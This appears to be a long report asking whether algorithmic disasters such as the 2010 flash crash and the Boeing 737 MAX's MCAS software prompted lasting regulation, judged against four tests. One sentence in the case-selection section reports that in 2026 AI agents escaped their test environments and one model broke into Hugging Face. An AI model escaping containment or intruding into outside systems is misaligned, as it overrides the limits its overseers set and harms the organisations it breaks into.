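# Did past algorithmic disasters work as warning shots for regulators?

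## The hope that a disaster will bring rules, and how to test it

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could move governments to act against a larger future risk. Many people who work on AI expect governments to regulate the most advanced systems only after such an event. They argue that the worst dangers of AI lie in the future and seem abstract. They expect a visible accident to make those dangers concrete and lead to rules, as plane crashes and reactor accidents did. They usually compare such an event to Chernobyl, the 1986 reactor explosion in Soviet Ukraine. Within five months, governments had agreed to two binding treaties on nuclear accidents.

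Nobody can yet test this reasoning against a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. But simpler automated systems have already done serious harm in share trading, aviation, welfare administration and driving, and governments have had years to respond. What they did is imperfect evidence of what they would do after another disaster.

### Who holds the hope

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV that the head of one leading AI company regards a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case because it "would get governments to regulate." Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* adds, also from Russell's account, that the executive expects a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later if governments don't step in.

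Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for early work on neural networks, makes a weaker claim. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*, quotes Hinton's prediction of an AI "Chernobyl" this year or next, perhaps an attack on a power system that causes a massive brownout. Such an event "may be enough to make people really pay attention". That is well short of predicting regulation, and much of what follows examines whether attention leads to it.

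Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, reviews the history of cars, aviation and nuclear power and thinks it plausible that AI will follow the same pattern, in which incidents lead to rules. Lupo attributes this pattern more to information than to fear. The weak points of complex technologies stay hidden until something breaks, and trade secrets keep outsiders from looking for them. An accident exposes how the technology works, and regulators can then write rules about what they find.

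Among people who worry about AI for a living, the hope is common enough to annoy some of them. Holly Elmore, a campaigner for pausing AI development, complains in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* of having heard "we just have to hope for warning shots" too many times to count, and calls it the AI safety version of the saying that regulation is written in blood. (Whether anyone should rely on a warning shot is a separate argument, for a later section; *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay from 2026, concludes that a usable one may never come.)

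People also mean different things by the term. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has collected several definitions. On the strictest, a warning shot has to be a global catastrophe that reduces later risk by raising concern. A "warning sign" is any event that raises concern, whatever its size. The definition used here is on the looser side, since the event may do little or no damage. But people can disagree about whether such an event is a warning or a minor bug that engineers can easily patch. As the pseudonymous writer Gwern put it in a remark quoted in a reply to Elmore's post, a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The definition therefore says "could", and whether a given event did move anyone still has to be established.

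### Why an event alone is not enough

Political scientists have studied whether disasters lead to new rules for forty years, without AI in mind, and this report relies mainly on two of their ideas to explain its cases. The older idea is John Kingdon's. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) recounts that Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy, and in a 1984 book described policymaking as three streams. The problem stream holds the conditions that people want government to address. The policy stream holds solutions, which officials, academics and lobbyists have often been refining for years before anyone needs them. The politics stream holds the public mood, election results and the views of whoever is in office. The three streams run largely independently of one another.

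Large change becomes possible in a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide. Even then, someone has to connect the three, and Kingdon calls the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. A disaster can supply the problem overnight and may increase political will for a while, but it doesn't supply a solution. If no workable proposal is ready when the window opens, the window may well close without producing new rules.

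Thomas Birkland studies disasters as focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that push a problem onto the policy agenda. Kingdon had used the term loosely, for powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences as well as crises, but Birkland limits it to crises. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, hits a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and the elite at the same time. This explains why plane crashes, where the deaths happen all at once and in one place, change agendas more readily than car crashes, even though flying is safer. Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell how focal an event was until its effects appear, and he looks for those effects over the following two years.

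Both accounts predict that an event alone is not enough to change policy. Kingdon held that focusing events need an "accompaniment", meaning ideas and worries already in circulation. Birkland says more emphatically that nothing guarantees an event will produce any policy change. Three American examples show how an event can occur without a response following.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, a bundle of criminal justice measures. The political right had wanted many of its provisions, perhaps most, for years. The commission that investigated the attacks started work more than a year after them and reported in 2004, when the main laws were already in place.

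After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, lax parents and much else. Congress settled on harsher penalties and more money for school security, which it had the power to legislate. Most of the other proposed causes implied remedies that it could not or would not adopt.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whom Birkland cites, found that civilian nuclear power was effectively dead as an option in the United States by 1974. That was five years before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is popularly blamed for ending it. The industry presented the accident to Congress as a success, because the backup systems had prevented something worse.

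Delay also helps those who oppose change, because reformers have to act while attention lasts, whereas their opponents can call for calm, point to the costs and wait. Baumgartner and Jones give another reason why so many policy areas go unchanged for decades, which they call a policy monopoly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises this as stable arrangements that control both how people define an issue and which institutions get to deal with it. A disaster has to break those arrangements before much else can happen.

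These theories explain well after the fact but predict poorly, as Birkland concedes about the theory of focusing events. When a disaster leads to a law, one can always find the accompanying conditions the theories call for, and when it leads to nothing, one can say they were missing. So the theories are more useful for suggesting questions about each case than for predicting its outcome.

### What counts as an algorithmic disaster

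An algorithmic disaster is serious harm in which an automated system's design or use was a main cause, whether or not the system used machine learning. This definition includes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used simple averaging to raise debts against welfare recipients. It also includes MCAS, the rule-based flight-control software involved in two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner.

Failures of simple software can help test a hope about advanced AI because the question is how governments behave, and much of what a government faces is the same after either kind of failure. In both, a machine acted faster or on a larger scale than people could check, outsiders could not see how it worked, and several organisations shared the responsibility. People who track such failures often don't distinguish sharply between the two kinds. One of the three incident collections that Lupo examines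 covers algorithms and automation alongside AI, and held 871 cases when Lupo counted. Using these failures is also practical, because it takes years to see whether a rule works, and most of the disasters old enough to have produced rules we can now judge involved simple software.

Governments may have had an easier job in these cases than they would have with advanced AI. Investigators can usually read a fixed rule and say what was wrong with it, but the behaviour of a trained model is much harder to explain.

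### The four tests

The claim that a disaster "led to regulation" may mean only that a legislature passed a law. Birkland's examples show how little such a law can change, so this report applies four tests to each case.

- **Adoption:** whether a government or regulator made a binding rule because of the event. Voluntary pledges, fines and criminal convictions do not count.
- **Fit:** whether the rule addresses the cause that investigators found.
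- **Reach:** whether the rule covers the whole class of systems or only the one that failed.
- **Survival:** whether the rule is still in force, and the authorities still enforce it, at least five years later.

Suppose hospitals use an automated cabinet to dispense drugs. A software update makes it miscalculate doses for children, harming eleven. Investigators find that the manufacturer never tested the update on children's doses. Within six months, parliament passes a law requiring nurses to sign a second form before taking a drug from that make of cabinet.

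The law meets the test of adoption, and the minister can fairly claim to have acted. It fails on fit because requiring a signature does not stop untested updates. It fails on reach because it changes nothing for rival cabinets or for the infusion pumps that receive their updates in the same way. Four years later the health ministry, short of nurses, stops checking the forms, so the law also fails on survival, although it remains on the statute book. A newspaper that counted only new laws would have called the episode a success.

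A rule passes the adoption test only if it was adopted because of the disaster. Kingdon's account implies that nearly every rule existed in draft before the disaster that gets the credit, so the test has to be whether the disaster helped get the draft adopted, and the evidence for that will sometimes be thin. The survival test requires a rule to have lasted five years, so as of December 2026 it is too early to judge any rule adopted after December 2021.

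### Who takes the blame

In the invented case, parliament regulated nurses after a manufacturer's mistake. This could plausibly happen, because rules tend to follow what the public thinks caused a disaster, and people with a stake in the matter compete to shape that view. Blame framing is the public account of who or what was at fault: an individual, an operator, a company, a regulator or the design of the system.

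American road safety measures changed as responsibility for the consequences of a crash shifted from the driver towards the manufacturer. For decades, as Lupo describes, policy aimed to prevent collisions through better roads, reliable brakes, and the education and policing of drivers. By 1966 about 50,000 people a year were dying in crashes. From the late 1960s another view spread, that some crashes are unavoidable and that manufacturers must build cars in which people survive them. Seat belts and airbags reflect this view.

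Officials have their own reasons to influence how a disaster is explained. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* describes how they avoid blame. They can manage presentation through spin, a well-timed announcement or silence. They can organise the work so that blame falls elsewhere, for instance by giving a risky task to an agency or contractor that will take the criticism if it goes wrong. They can also follow standard procedure, which makes them hard to fault. An automated system suits the last two methods rather well, because it can be both a contractor's product and a procedure.

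The evidence that officials behave like this is decent but not clear-cut. In *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, Hood, Jennings and colleagues studied two public exam failures, in Scotland in 2000 and in England in 2002. They tested whether officeholders under attack respond in a predictable order of stages, and estimated how each strategy affected the next day's level of blame. The stages did not quite match the hypothesis, but the results were consistent with the general idea of blame avoidance.

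*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who gets blamed when automated systems are involved in accidents. A car's crumple zone is the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, studied several well-known accidents and their press coverage, and found that a person can serve a similar function. People hold someone responsible who had only limited control over what the machine did, usually whoever was closest to it, such as the pilot, the plant operator or the driver. This helps protect the reputation of the technology and its maker.

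If Elish is right, fit is the test most at risk. A public that blames the operator will accept more training for operators, or a prosecution, and will see little reason to ask for a change in design. Lupo thinks the "blame game" may be a major obstacle to prevention, because it draws attention away from how people, machines and organisations fail together, while Hood thinks it can help to establish who was responsible. The effect probably depends on who is blaming whom. If a company and a regulator accuse each other in public, they will bring documents to light, but if blame settles early on one tired employee, everyone else has a reason to stop investigating.

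### How the cases were chosen

The sample contains six sets of events. The first is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and rebounded within about half an hour. The next three are MCAS, Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents as fraudsters. The fifth consists of two accidents with self-driving cars, involving Uber in Arizona in 2018 and Cruise in San Francisco in 2023. The last dates from 2026, when AI agents (AI models that can take actions, such as running code or using networks, as well as answer questions) escaped from the environments where companies were testing them. In July, one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

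The five older sets are included because an automated system was central to each, and because official inquiries or courts examined what went wrong, which the test of fit requires. They also come from different industries and three countries. The 2026 escapes are far too recent for the test of survival, and they fit the definition of a warning shot better than that of a disaster. They are included as an exception because they are the only events in the sample that involve advanced AI.

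All of them are famous, which makes them a biased sample. A failure becomes famous partly because it provokes hearings, resignations and laws; one that provoked nothing is hard even to find. Birkland admits to a version of this problem, noting that scholars tend to pick fields prone to disaster and so may be selecting their cases by the outcome they want to explain. The incident databases offer only a partial way out, since the three that Lupo examined all draw on media coverage. (Statistical studies of disasters and regulation do somewhat better, and a later section takes them up.)

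The bias should inflate adoption most, because new laws are part of what makes a disaster memorable. We could therefore infer little about ordinary failures even if most of these cases pass the adoption test. If several fail it despite their publicity, that is stronger evidence against the hope that disasters bring rules than the count alone would suggest. The direction of the bias is harder to guess for fit, reach and survival, because fame brings better investigators but also more pressure to pass something quickly.

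## The 2010 flash crash: trading halts that lasted and an audit trail under revision

American regulators had their first new rule in force five weeks after the flash crash, more than three months before their staff published a full explanation of the crash. They kept adding rules for years, and several are still in force, so this case gives fairly good support to the hope that disasters bring regulation. But the crash also led to a trading database that cost several times its estimate, and to a plan to regulate trading algorithms directly that the regulator eventually dropped.

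### What happened on May 6

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts on future prices. Their staffs published a joint report on the crash on September 30, 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), the best-known academic study of the event, quotes the report's account at length.

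Investors were already nervous that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It trades only electronically, on a Chicago exchange run by CME Group. The mutual fund company wanted to protect its large portfolio of shares against a fall in prices.

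Each minute, the program was set to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's total trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the full sale took. Traders use rules like this to keep a big order from overwhelming a quiet market. The rule depends on there being plenty of willing buyers when trading is heavy, which was not the case on May 6.

Many of the first to buy from the fund were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions. They soon held as many contracts as they wanted and began selling, often to one another. This raised trading volume without bringing in anyone who meant to keep the contracts. The fund's program still counted these trades as volume and sold faster.

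Suppose 30,000 contracts change hands in one minute. The program sells 2,700 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400, into a market with no more real buyers than before. (The 2,700 is close to the true average, since the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes to 2:45.)

The fall spread to shares through arbitrageurs, traders who profit from small price gaps between markets. They bought the cheap E-minis and sold shares, or funds that tracked the same index. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained, under 1% of that morning's level.

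At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard triggers when the next trade would set off a chain of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a given level. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, but no order could execute. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The fund's program kept selling as the price rose and finished at about 2:51.

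Some individual shares fell much further. Their ordinary buyers had withdrawn, and in some cases the only bids left were stub quotes, which dealers post at absurd prices, such as one cent, to satisfy a duty to quote and don't expect anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, for example, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 by 2:50, according to another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

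Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers, agreed to cancel all of these trades but let those at prices closer to the 2:40 level stand.

### From a fund to a class of firms to one man

The staffs of the two agencies issued their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days after the crash. They found no evidence of hacking, terrorism or a "fat finger" error, in which a trader types the wrong number. They mentioned one unnamed account that had only sold, accounting for about 9% of the volume, but added that this trader and others had placed hedges of similar size before.

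By September the official explanation began with that account, and CME Group (2010) objected. It replied that the 75,000 contracts were a genuine hedge and made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. CME Group was defending its own market, and these percentages greatly understate the seller's weight against the buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, because much of the volume was high-frequency traders dealing with each other. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, took a broader view in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010), saying there was "no one culprit".

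High-frequency traders were a more popular target than a mutual fund. Kirilenko and colleagues, all of whom had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, could check these traders' conduct directly because they had a record of every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before, including the accounts on each side. Over 15,000 accounts had traded. The researchers first picked out those that bought and sold all day while holding little, then classed the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders. On the three ordinary days, those 16 accounts did about 34% of all trading.

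The study compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price, to see whether the relationship changed during the crash. It didn't change for high-frequency traders, who tended to add to their holdings in the same seconds that prices rose and cut them when prices fell, on May 6 as on the days before. Slower market makers ordinarily did the reverse, but their pattern changed as prices collapsed. Together, high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. Shortly before the five-second pause, as prices dropped further, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier.

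This makes it hard to say that high-frequency traders malfunctioned or set off the crash. But although they provided a third of the market's activity on a normal day, they could absorb very little when someone needed to sell in bulk. They had no duty to do more, because the E-mini market imposes no obligations on market makers. As far as anyone has shown, each program did roughly what its owner had built it to do, so regulators had no defective product to ban.

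In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao at the request of the United States. Sarao traded futures from a suburban house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to give other traders a false picture of supply and demand. They alleged that his spoofing had contributed materially to the crash. *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) put the combined maximum sentence on the original 22 counts at 380 years.

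Aldrich and colleagues doubt the allegation. They examined every order in the E-mini market to the millisecond, including those that never led to a trade. They found a heavy surplus of sell orders in the hour before the crash, consistent with Sarao's spoofing, but only at prices too far from the market for anyone to accept. Across a variety of sample days, they found little or no relationship between such distant surpluses and later price changes, and any statistically detectable effect was minuscule. They concluded that the fund's sale, in an already unsettled market, was enough to explain the crash.

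They concede that they can't rule out every other way Sarao's orders could have contributed to the crash, since some trading program may have been watching those distant orders and reacted to them. Even then, they argue, neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen the result. And if such a small trader could bring down the whole market, the market's structure would be "alarmingly fragile", so convicting him would hardly have excused its design.

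Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, according to the news report *'Flash crash' trader sentenced to time served*. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already served in prison and a year of home detention. Prosecutors had asked for leniency because Sarao had helped them find other cheats.

If Sarao had been arrested early, people might have blamed him alone, as in Elish's cases, and regulators might have focused their rules more on policing individual cheats. But the main American rules on trading halts were in force two years before anyone outside the investigation had heard of him.

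### A pause for every share

The pauses came first because regulators could support them without settling what caused the crash. By May 18 the staffs expected the exchanges to propose circuit breakers, meaning automatic trading halts, for individual shares. American exchanges had used circuit breakers for the whole market since the crash of 1987, but the fall on May 6 was too small to trigger them. As in Kingdon's account of policymaking, the solution existed before the problem it was applied to.

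The first version of the trading halts began on June 10, 2010. If a large company's share price moved by 10% within five minutes, every exchange stopped trading the shares for five minutes. Regulators extended the halts to nearly all other shares over the following year or so. In November 2010 the SEC approved exchange rules that banned stub quotes by requiring dealers to quote within a set distance of the market price.

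The early circuit breakers tripped only after a bad trade had happened, and a single mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy stock. This happened to the Washington Post Company within a week of their introduction. In April 2011 the exchanges proposed a replacement called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a moving price band. The SEC approved it as a pilot in May 2012, and it started in April 2013.

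A central processor uses the average price of trades over the last five minutes as a share's reference price. For large companies, the band ordinarily extends 5% either side of that price. If the reference price is $40, about where Accenture traded before the crash, the band runs from $38.00 to $42.00. If the average then slips to $39.80, the band doesn't move, because the processor updates the reference price only when the average has moved by at least 1%. At $39.60 it updates, and the band becomes $37.62 to $41.58. A share can therefore fall a long way in a day without a halt, provided it falls slowly.

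Suppose the reference price is still $40 when many sell orders arrive. The lowest offer drops to $38.00, the bottom of the band, while the best bid is $37.50. Nobody may trade at $37.50 because it is below the band. The share enters what the plan calls a limit state, and a 15-second clock starts.

If buyers take all the shares on offer at $38.00 within those 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause everywhere the share trades, and trading restarts with an auction. If the auction price is $37.00, that becomes the new reference price, with a band from $35.15 to $38.85. Under these rules, those who sold Accenture shares for a cent on May 6 could not have sold below roughly $38 until a pause and an auction had given buyers time to return.

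### Whether the pauses work

The best argument for halts was the five-second pause in Chicago, after which the E-mini turned around almost at once. Aldrich and colleagues give a reason for caution about crediting the pause. They found that the public feed of trades in a large fund tracking the S&P 500 began to lag just as the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to mark delayed reports as late, and the recovery followed immediately.

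Traders may have stepped back because they no longer trusted the prices on their screens, then returned once the data made sense again. In that case, the pause has been credited with an effect it didn't cause, or it was necessary but not sufficient. The researchers call these observations preliminary, and the delays may have been only a symptom of frantic trading.

The evidence on limit up-limit down is mixed. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a paper by two SEC economists, compared the new system with the circuit breakers it replaced. Pauses became significantly rarer in the larger, more liquid shares and significantly more common in the rest. Most limit states ended within 15 seconds without a pause, as the designers had hoped. After a pause, prices tended to return to the earlier band, which suggests that many pauses resulted from a temporary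 shortage of buyers or sellers rather than real news.

Moise and Flaherty, however, found no overall reduction in mistaken trades under the new system compared with the old one. They used cancelled trades as a stand-in because their data did not show why a trade was cancelled. Cancellations fell during the first phase, when the bands covered only the larger shares, but they also fell among shares that had no bands yet, so the bands can't have caused all of the drop. Cancellations rose again in the second phase, once the bands applied to everything.

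The system faced a much harder test on August 24, 2015, when share prices opened sharply lower after heavy falls in Asia. It declared nearly 1,300 pauses that day in about 470 shares and funds. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares but hold a basket of other investments. Dealers price these funds by adding up the value of their holdings. Many of those holdings were paused or not yet open, so dealers couldn't calculate the total and withdrew. The prices of some funds then fell far below the value of their holdings, which caused more pauses.

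Part of the trouble was that a share with no opening trade took its first reference price from the midpoint of the opening quotes, which could be nonsense. The exchanges switched to the previous day's closing price and stopped rival markets from resuming trade in a share before its listing exchange had reopened. The system can also malfunction, as it did in June 2024, when a fault in the price bands halted dozens of shares and Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive stock briefly appeared to have lost more than 99% of its value.

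The pauses make it very difficult for a large company's shares to trade at one cent, and the SEC considered that reason enough to make limit up-limit down permanent in 2019. Nobody has shown that the pauses make markets calmer in general.

### The audit trail

In May 2010, the investigators wrote that trading took microseconds, but their means of collecting the data were "neither standardized nor fully automated". They took almost five months to reconstruct the afternoon of the crash.

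On May 26, twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single database that would follow every order in American shares and options from start to finish. The proposal was so elaborate that work on it had probably begun before the crash, which then gave it urgency. The SEC adopted it in July 2012 as Rule 613, which ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build and run what became the Consolidated Audit Trail. The SEC did not approve their detailed plan until 2016. They replaced their first contractor in 2019 and completed the system in 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

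The audit trail also cost far more than expected. Global Relay, a compliance firm, puts the originally approved 2025 operating budget at about $249 million, more than four times an earlier estimate of $55.8 million. The SEC has since cut that budget by about $92 million. Brokers and exchanges fought over who should pay, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement the SEC had approved in 2023. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the court objected mainly that the SEC had not properly justified letting exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers. A two-year stopgap now splits the audit trail's charge for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

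The database also drew complaints about privacy. The American Securities Association, an industry group, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", and in 2026 the SEC permanently stopped collecting details that identify individual investors.

In August 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told staff to draft the repeal of Rule 613, which requires the consolidated audit trail (CAT). *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (Roland, 2026) dates the plan to August 11. The audit trail would continue in a different form, because Atkins also called for a new rule under which exchanges and brokers would report to the SEC itself, using the existing infrastructure. His instructions are reproduced in *SEC chair says fundamental changes should be made to CAT* (Markets Media).

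The SEC formally proposed this on November 20. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that a new Rule 17a-26 would require substantially the same information, Congress would fund the system from the federal budget, and annual operating costs would fall by more than $100 million. Several of the loudest critics support the proposal, including the American Securities Association and SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association (*SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail*, Traders Magazine, 2026).

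Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives January 25, 2027 as the deadline for comments, and the SEC has set no date for a final decision. Until it makes one, Rule 613 stays in force. The SEC has proposed a restructuring, with a new owner and a new source of money for much the same data. This adds a risk, because a future Congress could withhold the database's funding without repealing anything.

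The audit trail covers shares and options but not futures, where the crash began. This gap gets less attention than the trail's cost. The CFTC gets its own records from the Chicago exchange, which made the study by Kirilenko and colleagues possible, but anyone reconstructing another crash like that of May 6 would still have to combine two regulators' data.

### Rules for the algorithms themselves

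Trading halts and databases leave firms largely free to build their trading programs as they like. American regulators have tried several times to regulate how the programs are built, with less success.

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to run automatic checks that catch orders exceeding a client's credit limit or looking like mistakes before they reach an exchange. Some brokers had previously let clients trade directly under the broker's name without any checks. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, though it is often listed as a response to the crash. It is also unclear whether the rule would have stopped the fund's program, because the order was deliberate and well within the fund's means.

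The market access rule didn't prevent Knight Capital's losses either. On August 1, 2012, the large broker started using new software, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. A disused function on that server became active again and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over four million unwanted trades and lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined the firm $12 million the following year, in its first case under the rule.

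Knight's collapse and several failures at exchanges did more than the flash crash to bring about Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity). The rule, adopted in 2014, requires exchanges, clearing houses and some large trading platforms to test their systems and report breakdowns. It does not cover brokers such as Knight. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

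The most direct attempt came from the CFTC, which regulates the market where the crash began. Its Regulation AT (for automated trading), proposed in November 2015, would have required many firms that trade futures by algorithm to register with the agency and to test and limit their programs. It would also have let officials see the programs' source code without a subpoena. Trading firms regard their code as their most valuable secret, and they fought this provision hard. The agency softened it in 2016, but in June 2020, under new leadership, the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to withdraw the whole proposed rule. Later that year they adopted a short set of general principles for exchanges instead.

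The proposal came five and a half years after the crash, far longer than Birkland's two years, and by then any political will the crash had created was long gone.

The European Union went further than the United States. Its revised financial markets law, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. Firms that trade by algorithm must notify their regulator, test their programs, set limits on them, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. High-frequency firms need a licence and must keep records of every order. Firms whose algorithms act as market makers must keep quoting for most of the trading day. This duty addresses the weakness that Kirilenko and colleagues described, but it lapses in exceptional conditions such as extreme volatility. The American crash influenced what European officials put in the law, but they were already due to revise the earlier one.

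### The four tests

| Measure | Adoption | Fit | Reach | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts for individual shares | Yes, within five weeks | Partial | Nearly all American shares and exchange-traded funds; no futures | Yes, permanent since 2019 |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Yes, though probably planned earlier | Speeds up investigation; prevents little | American shares and options; no futures | Yes, but under revision |
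| Market access rule | Doubtful; proposed before the crash | Poor | All brokers with direct access to exchanges | Yes |
| Regulation SCI | Mostly because of later failures | Poor | Exchanges and large platforms; not brokers like Knight | Yes, but the SEC dropped its extension |
| Regulation AT | No | Would have been good | None | None |
| MiFID II on algorithms | In part | Good | Algorithmic trading across EU markets | Yes |

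The most debatable entry in the table is how well the halts fit the crash. The joint report describes a nervous market, then a selling program that ignored price, intermediaries who could hold very little, and finally absurd prices in individual shares. The halts and the ban on stub quotes act only on the end of that sequence. None of the American rules in the table limits how a selling program may respond to volume, so a fund could run much the same program today. This approach is defensible because a pause works whether the trigger is a fund, a spoofer or badly installed software, and regulators might have adopted nothing if they had waited to agree on the cause.

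The reforms that followed the flash crash covered the stock market well but other markets poorly. In October 2014, the price of US government bonds rose sharply and fell back within about twelve minutes, with no news to explain it. The new trading halts did not cover that market, though it was at least as important as the stock market.

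## Boeing's MCAS: two crashes, a new certification law and the return of delegated powers

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, left regulators with a defective program to ban, unlike the flash crash. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. After the first crash, off Indonesia in October 2018, American regulators reminded pilots of an existing procedure. The second, in Ethiopia in March 2019, led to a worldwide grounding and a new American law on certifying aircraft. Regulators also took some powers away from Boeing but have since returned them.

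### Why the 737 MAX had MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was selling a new, more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing decided it had no time to design a new aircraft in response. Instead, it put larger engines on the 737, which dates from 1967. The fullest public account of what followed is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

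The engines on the previous 737 hung only 17 inches above the ground. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. On the MAX, engine thrust at a high angle tended to pitch the nose up even more. In one test manoeuvre, the control column also became easier to pull as the angle rose, which the certification rules do not allow.

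Boeing first tried adding small metal vanes to the wings. When those didn't solve the problem, it added MCAS, which pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only when speed, angle of attack and G-force were all high, and it could turn the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the G-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer's full nose-down range is just under five degrees, so two uncorrected commands could now use it up, compared with eight under the old limit.

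Dropping the G-force condition also left MCAS dependent on a single sensor. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. These sensors are exposed and fairly fragile. Bloomberg, cited by the House committee, counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s of ground equipment or birds damaging them on American aircraft.

If the sensor in use gave a falsely high reading, MCAS turned the stabilizer nose-down for up to about nine seconds. The pilot could reverse this with a thumb switch on the control column. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS acted again because the reading was still high. This went on until the pilots cut electric power to the stabilizer with two switches between their seats.

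Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, its refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version used two sensors, acted only once per activation and had less power over the stabilizer. Pilots could override it by pulling back on the column.

### What pilots and regulators did not know

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost its customers money. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an older system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling MCAS new might have "a greater certification and training impact".

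On March 30, 2016, Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS. About three hours later, its chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

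Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabilizer and react within about four seconds, a figure taken from FAA guidance. In November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents but did not tell the FAA, whose rules did not require it to.

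The rest of the analysis depended on the reaction time. Because Boeing assumed pilots would react quickly, it treated an unwanted activation of MCAS as a manageable fault and did not rate it as dangerous enough to need a second sensor. A Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the sensor gave bad data, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down.

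The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but an international panel of regulators found that the agency's staff had received the information in fragments, spread among groups that did not talk to one another. FAA staff wrote 88 issue papers on features of the MAX that needed special attention, and none was about MCAS. Boeing maintains that it told the FAA many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff watched it operate during flight tests.

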